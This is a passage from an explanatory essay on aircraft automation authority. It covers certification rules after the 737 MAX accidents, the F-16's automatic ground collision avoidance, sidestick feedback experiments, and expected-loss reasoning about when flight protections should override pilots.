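The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or operate its controls without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The FAA must itself check a safety assessment's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it can delegate review of the assessment to the manufacturer's staff. The NTSB had asked for better checks of those assumptions.

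The act also barred the FAA from certifying, after December 2022, any new airliner whose alerting system did not rank warnings and help the crew decide what to do first. The 737's older system does not do this. Two versions of the MAX, the short MAX 7 and the long MAX 10, were still awaiting approval, and a new alerting system would have made their cockpits different from those of the MAX aircraft already flying.

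Congress exempted them that month, but in return required the calculated angle of attack and a proper way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must add both to the MAX aircraft they already have within three years of the MAX 10's certification. The compromise deals with the false alerts that occurred in the two accidents, but when any other failure sets off alerts, the crew must sort them out without the ranking that Congress had thought necessary.

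Neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10 had FAA approval at the start of 2026, although they first flew in 2018 and 2021. Part of the delay came from an unrelated problem, an engine anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet. The deadline for retrofitting the two improvements to the existing fleet is counted from the MAX 10's approval, so each delay to that approval also postponed the deadline.

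The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the agency's general rule on system failures to standardise how manufacturers assess airliner systems, including flight controls. The revision took effect on 26 September and addresses four NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations, according to Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024).

An important part of the new rule concerns latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. If two failures together could destroy the aircraft and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the chance that the hidden one is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. Suppose that a hidden fault has probability $p$ of being present and that the second failure occurs $\lambda$ times an hour. The rate of the combination is about

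$$p\,\lambda \leq 10^{-9}$$

With $p$ at its maximum of $10^{-3}$, the second failure may happen no more than once in a million hours. Without the cap on $p$, a manufacturer could satisfy the inequality with a fault present on half of all flights, as long as the second part was reliable enough. Only one component would then prevent an accident on those flights. The failed accelerometer in the Malaysia Airlines 777 was a hidden fault of this kind. The new rule applies to designs that manufacturers submit after it took effect, so most aircraft in service today will never have to meet it.

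### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

The rules leave open the largest choice, between hard and soft limits. The FAA's 2023 conditions state that a pilot "may or may not" be able to override the limits, and apply the same six requirements to both kinds. According to SKYbrary, a US industry-government safety programme asked four manufacturers for "hard or soft limits" without preferring either, and all four agreed to build protection into their future designs.

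Manufacturers also decide much of the detail. Airbus picked the 30-degree pitch limit, and the FAA's role was to check in flight tests that it was suitable. If the aircraft cannot easily reach 0 g from level flight, the FAA lets the applicant propose and justify a pitch rate that is adequate in the most critical situation. Boeing had to meet the rules on column force and chose MCAS to do so. The FAA still describes such choices as the manufacturer's responsibility, and says that MCAS stays because Boeing has not offered a comparable replacement.

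The manufacturer first judges how serious each failure would be, and that judgement determines how reliable the system must be and how many sensors it needs. Because Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major", the system needed just one vane. Since 2020 the FAA has had to check such assumptions itself, but it still checks only the cases the manufacturer has thought of, which would not have included the spikes on Flight 72.

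## Can authority depend on the situation?

On fly-by-wire airliners, authority already shifts during a flight. An Airbus pilot cannot stall the aircraft in normal law but can in alternate law. Alpha floor sets go-around thrust without crew input. Since the Bilbao accident, an A320 pilot can leave the stall protection more easily below 200 feet than higher up. Designers could go further and make authority depend on the danger at each moment, as a system on the F-16 fighter already does.

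### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, pulls the aircraft clear and gives control back to the pilot. It guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, cites US Air Force statistics that these crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Often the pilot has lost track of which way is up, or has fainted in a hard turn because high g drains blood from the brain.

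In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) judge that the earlier systems, which mostly warned the pilot, were not enough. This is because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly, and false alarms teach pilots to distrust warnings.

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes the sequence, which the computers repeat throughout the flight:

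1. They read the terrain heights ahead of the aircraft from a stored digital map, sort them by distance and keep the highest point in each distance band. This gives a side view of the ground.
2. They calculate the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb, and it depends on the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
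3. They compare the path with the side view, allowing for errors in both.
4. If the path clears the ground, they leave the pilot alone. At the last moment when a recovery would still work, the autopilot flies it.

The pull has to be hard because fighters dive fast. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a recovery that began at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots. For an assumed 60-degree dive, the pull-out formula gives a height loss of about 4,400 feet at 5 g and about 10,800 feet at 2.5 g, an airliner's limit.

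### Why the recovery starts so late

Skoog's team ranked its design criteria for Auto GCAS. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot's mission, and only then prevent collisions. Although preventing collisions is the system's purpose, ranking it last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and it can't protect them while it is off.

The team therefore had to find out when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold. They rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the comfort threshold and the last moment at which the strongest recovery would just clear the ground. If the automation acts within that time, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

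Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which does not work across different dives. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft drops about 1,400 feet in a 60-degree dive at 650 knots, but about 90 feet in a 5-degree dive at 400 knots. The team measured time instead. According to Lyons and colleagues, the same time criterion suits every type of aircraft, provided that the recovery uses much of the aircraft's manoeuvring capability. A gentle recovery would have to start earlier, while the pilot still had good reasons not to pull up.

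Waiting also improves the evidence that the pilot needs help. Let $u$ be the chance, before the dive, that the pilot is unconscious or disoriented, and $s$ the share of alert pilots who would not yet have pulled up. If the pilot has still not pulled up, the chance that something is wrong is

$$\frac{u}{u+(1-u)\,s}$$

As an invented example, suppose that $u$ is 1 in 1,000 and that half of alert pilots would still be diving four seconds before the last possible recovery. At that point, the chance that this pilot is in trouble is 0.2%. If only 1 alert pilot in 10,000 would wait until the final instant, the chance rises to 91% by then. The automation can take over with little risk of being wrong because it has given the pilot time to recover first.

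### How a pilot overrides it

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS on or off, and Lockheed Martin also mentions an override function. The team that developed the system on a test F-16 found it hard to decide how much override to allow. According to a review of the system by NLR, the team at first let pilots override a recovery at any time because pilots insisted on final authority. The team changed its mind after testing. Skoog reported that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, and that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take it below the minimum height the recovery was meant to protect.

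An aircraft in a 60-degree dive at 650 knots loses about 285 feet of altitude in 0.3 seconds. A recovery that starts at the last possible moment leaves no room for that loss, and a disoriented pilot is likely to push the wrong way. Automation that acts later causes fewer false activations but leaves less room for the pilot to override it.

A pilot can still help with the recovery. In one save that Lockheed Martin describes, a student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled more g. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can also start a recovery, using a separate function that hands the aircraft to the same autopilot.

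### Saves and false activations

Before Auto GCAS entered service, the test F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots, according to Skoog, and the system had saved that aircraft in 1995. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter squadrons, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in the final development tests, which ended in 2010. By the statistical rule for samples with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560.

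Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. It gave the same figures, as a minimum, when it announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* and, for the date, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The figures may be old, because the company's own page gives the same count while still describing installations in 2019 and 2020 as plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

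Counting saves also requires judging what would have happened without the system. On the F-22, another fighter with a version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Some saves leave little doubt. In Airman magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, an instructor recalls a student who had lost consciousness and was less than four seconds from impact when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed.

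None of these accounts gives the number of unneeded recoveries in squadron service. Indirect evidence suggests that pilots can tolerate them. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued a recovery that matched their own training, and two chevrons on the head-up display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. But these pilots had watched the system work many times, and Skoog, who managed the project, co-authored the study.

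Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS could also cause harm. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help them fly closer to the ground. The nuisance budget applies to pilots who fly as they did before they had the system.

NLR recommends considering automatic ground collision avoidance for wider use, after checking where it might impede normal commercial flying. The obvious difficulty is landing, when airline pilots deliberately fly towards the ground and do not raise the nose until the last seconds. Not pulling up earlier is therefore no evidence of trouble. The system would have to determine where the runway is and whether the crew intends to land on it.

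### Making a sidestick signal the limit

Auto GCAS shifts authority between the pilot and the automation in a single step. Engineers at Delft University of Technology tried something more gradual, a sidestick that lets the pilot feel what the protection is doing. The springs in an Airbus sidestick give the same resistance in the middle of the envelope as at alpha max, so the pilot cannot feel when the computers start to alter an input.

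An early version by Ellerbroek, Rodriguez Martin and colleagues stiffened and vibrated the stick near a limit, and shifted its centre position when the aircraft went well past the margin. Pilots performed better with it in both test scenarios. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues then tested three more designs on a simulated A320 in *Flying by Feeling* (2021).

| What the pilot felt | Who flew it | Result |
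|---|---|---|
| A tick on leaving the safe envelope, shaking at low speed, a stiffer stick near the limit, and a shift in the stick's centre when the aircraft needed a correction | 11 Airbus pilots, in windshear and icing, with and without the feedback | No significant change in performance, safety margins or workload |
| Sawtooth vibrations that indicated which way to correct | 24 private pilots, in windshear, four runs with the feedback and four without | Average height loss of 286 m with feedback and 294 m without, which is no significant difference |
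| A stiffer stick whose centre moved towards the input that would end the protection | 12 pilots with the feedback and 12 without, for four runs, then four runs without it for everyone | Average height loss on the first run of 316 m with feedback and 394 m without |

The vibrations seemed to help pilots learn faster, but the effect was not statistically significant. Force feedback gave the clearest result. On the first run, pilots who had it exceeded the angle-of-attack limit by less, or for less time, than the other groups did. The difference was significant compared with pilots who had felt only vibrations, but not compared with those who had no feedback (p ≈ 0.10). The pilots without feedback caught up within the four runs.

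Van Baelen and colleagues conclude that feedback through the stick makes pilots more aware of the protection. Pilots in the first experiment reported this afterwards, but questionnaires in the other two experiments showed no significant change in awareness, so the researchers infer the improvement there from how the pilots flew. Even so, the force feedback result is some evidence against the unpublished Boeing and Calspan finding that rising force is poorly suited to a sidestick.

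The main objection to force feedback is that pilots may come to depend on it. When the researchers removed it, the pilots who had trained with it flew worse, and some said they were missing information. Van Baelen and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to provide it all the time. That would be difficult on a real Airbus, because the feedback needs the same air data as the protection. A crew that lost its airspeed readings, as on Air France Flight 447, could lose the feedback at the same time as the protection.

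A stick of this kind would also respond to false data. On Lufthansa Flight 1829, it would have pushed forward for 55 minutes, but the crew would at least have felt that the protection was lowering the nose, which they could not feel through the Airbus stick. The participants at Delft knew about the feedback and expected emergencies, so the experiments cannot show whether a stick that suddenly moves would startle an airline crew.

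### Billings's case for the pilot in command

In *Aviation Automation* (1997), the former NASA scientist Charles Billings made the best-known argument for leaving the pilot in charge. He argued that the pilot must be in command of the flight because the pilot is responsible for its safety. To be in command, the pilot must be involved and informed, so the automation has to be predictable and the pilot has to be able to monitor it. Rogers's demand for an override and the wording of federal rule 91.3 are based on the same link between responsibility and authority.

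Billings's conditions explain what went wrong on the 737 MAX better than a simple demand for an override does. The pilots had a switch that could stop MCAS, but Boeing had kept the system out of their manual, so by his standard they lacked the information they needed to be in command.

The argument that pilots should have final authority because they are responsible is weaker when they cannot use that authority. A pilot who has fainted cannot act, and the captain of Qantas Flight 72 had about two seconds to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that it may be unwise to hold someone who had too little time to decide and act responsible merely because the designers had granted them full authority. If so, responsibility gives no reason to reserve the decision for the human.

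### When should a machine take over unasked?

Inagaki and Sheridan use driving examples to distinguish failing to do something necessary from doing something dangerous. A driver who does not brake behind a slowing car makes the first error, and a driver who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car makes the second. Auto GCAS corrects a pilot's failure to act, while a hard limit blocks something the pilot is trying to do.

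Their computer can be wrong about the situation and about what the person is doing. Let $d$ be the chance that it recognises a real danger, $m$ the chance that it reads the person's behaviour correctly, and $h$ the chance that the person responds to a warning or yields to a stiffer control. If the two judgements fail independently, the chances of preventing an accident are

$$\text{warning or soft limit: } d\,m\,h \qquad \text{hard limit: } d\,m$$

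Suppose, using invented figures, that $d = 0.95$, $m = 0.99$, and people heed 70% of warnings and yield to 80% of soft limits. The warning then prevents 66% of accidents, the soft limit 75% and the hard limit 94%. Since $h$ cannot exceed 1, the hard limit can never do worse than the other two on this measure, whatever the figures. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a machine may need to take over without being asked, even in a system designed around the human.

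In the same model, however, if the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one 1% of the time, and only one hard pull in 10,000 is dangerous, a hard limit blocks about 105 proper manoeuvres for each dangerous one it stops. A warning or a soft limit is wrong just as often, but it lets the pilot carry on. Inagaki and Sheridan describe this difference in words but do not give it a value, so their formulas cannot show when the benefits of a hard limit outweigh its mistakes.

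People also react differently when automation acts for them and when it blocks them. In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes, though that system prevented more accidents than a warning did. The computer never made a mistake there, so drivers objected to being blocked even when it was right. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest soft protection as a compromise, because the driver can take authority back by pushing harder.

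### Weighing a missed danger against a false one

A simple rule adds the missing losses. Let $p$ be the chance that the danger is real, $M$ the loss if it is real and the automation does nothing, and $F$ the loss if it is false and the automation acts. Assume that acting removes a real danger completely. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of $pM$, and acting has an expected loss of $(1-p)F$. The automation should act if

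$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The chance $p$ depends on how often the danger occurs as well as on the sensors. If real dangers set off the protection $R$ times per million flight hours and false readings do so $E$ times, then $p = R/(R+E)$. Suppose $R$ is 4, an invented figure. With a single vane, the earlier round figure of one wrong reading in 100,000 hours makes $E$ 10, so $p$ is 29%. If the protection needs two vanes to agree and one failure in a hundred affects both, $E$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 98%.

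The losses below are also invented, and are for a stall protection that pushes the nose down. On their scale, 1,000 means losing the aircraft and everyone on board. In cruise, the crew has the height to recover from most stalls, but a false activation injures people who are not strapped in. At 300 feet, the crew has little chance of recovering from either a stall or a false push towards the ground.

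| | Cruise | 300 feet, on approach |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the stall is real and the automation does nothing, $M$ | 100 | 900 |
| Loss if the stall is false and the automation acts, $F$ | 30 | 600 |
| Lowest $p$ at which it should act | 23% | 40% |
| One vane, $p$ = 29% | Act (29 against 21) | Do not act (261 against 426) |
| Two vanes that agree, $p$ = 98% | Act (98 against 0.6) | Act (882 against 12) |

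When time is short, the automation has the advantage if its data are good. If moving from cruise to 300 feet raised only the loss from a real stall, the automation should act at a $p$ as low as 3%. But the crew also has no time to undo a false activation, which raises the threshold to 40%. The computers also have less time to check a doubtful reading, so $p$ may stay low when a wrong decision would do the most harm. With one vane, the automation should act in cruise and hold back near the ground.

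Even without better sensors, designers can change the result by making a false activation less harmful. If the protection at 300 feet stopped the nose from rising further but did not push it down, $F$ might fall to 200. The threshold would then be 18%, and the automation should act even on one vane's reading.

The original MCAS fails the test by a wide margin. The MAX's basic stall behaviour met the rules without it, so its absence would do little harm. With $M$ at 1 and $F$ at 300, MCAS should act only if $p$ is above 99.7%, and even two agreeing vanes would not make $p$ that high. Boeing's redesign raised $p$ by comparing the vanes, but it also needed to reduce $F$, so it limited MCAS to one activation that the pilots could counter with the column.

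### Where the rule can mislead

The result is only as reliable as the estimate of $p$. Before Flight 72, Airbus put the chance of a false pitch-down at less than one in a billion per flight hour. With $R$ still at 4 per million hours, that figure would have made $p$ higher than 99.9%, and the rule would have supported both pitch-downs. A designer who has overlooked a failure will also leave it out of the calculation. A physically impossible reading, like the spikes on Flight 72, should therefore put $p$ near zero regardless of the failure statistics.

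The other difficulty is confusion over who is in control. If the computers recalculated $p$, $M$ and $F$ throughout a flight and moved authority whenever the balance changed, a pilot could not know in advance whether the next pull on the stick would work. Near the threshold, authority could switch back and forth, much as the flight director bars on Air France Flight 447 disappeared and reappeared several times. Billings's condition that automation be predictable therefore still applies when the balance favors giving the machine authority.

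Designers can avoid most of this by doing the calculation on the ground and building in a few fixed conditions that crews can learn. Auto GCAS has one trigger and one familiar manoeuvre, and chevrons show the pilot that it is coming. The 200-foot condition in the A320's software is also fixed. Fixed conditions are somewhat less accurate, since no single height suits every gust or runway, but pilots can train for them.

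How authority returns to the pilot also matters. Auto GCAS gives control back once the aircraft is climbing away from the ground. An Airbus that rejects its air data gives control back because its computers no longer have reliable readings, and this may happen when the crew is least ready to take over. Under the rule, a low $p$ is a reason for the protection not to act, but it does not mean the pilot will do better. The loss $M$ therefore has to include what a surprised crew is likely to do with the aircraft.
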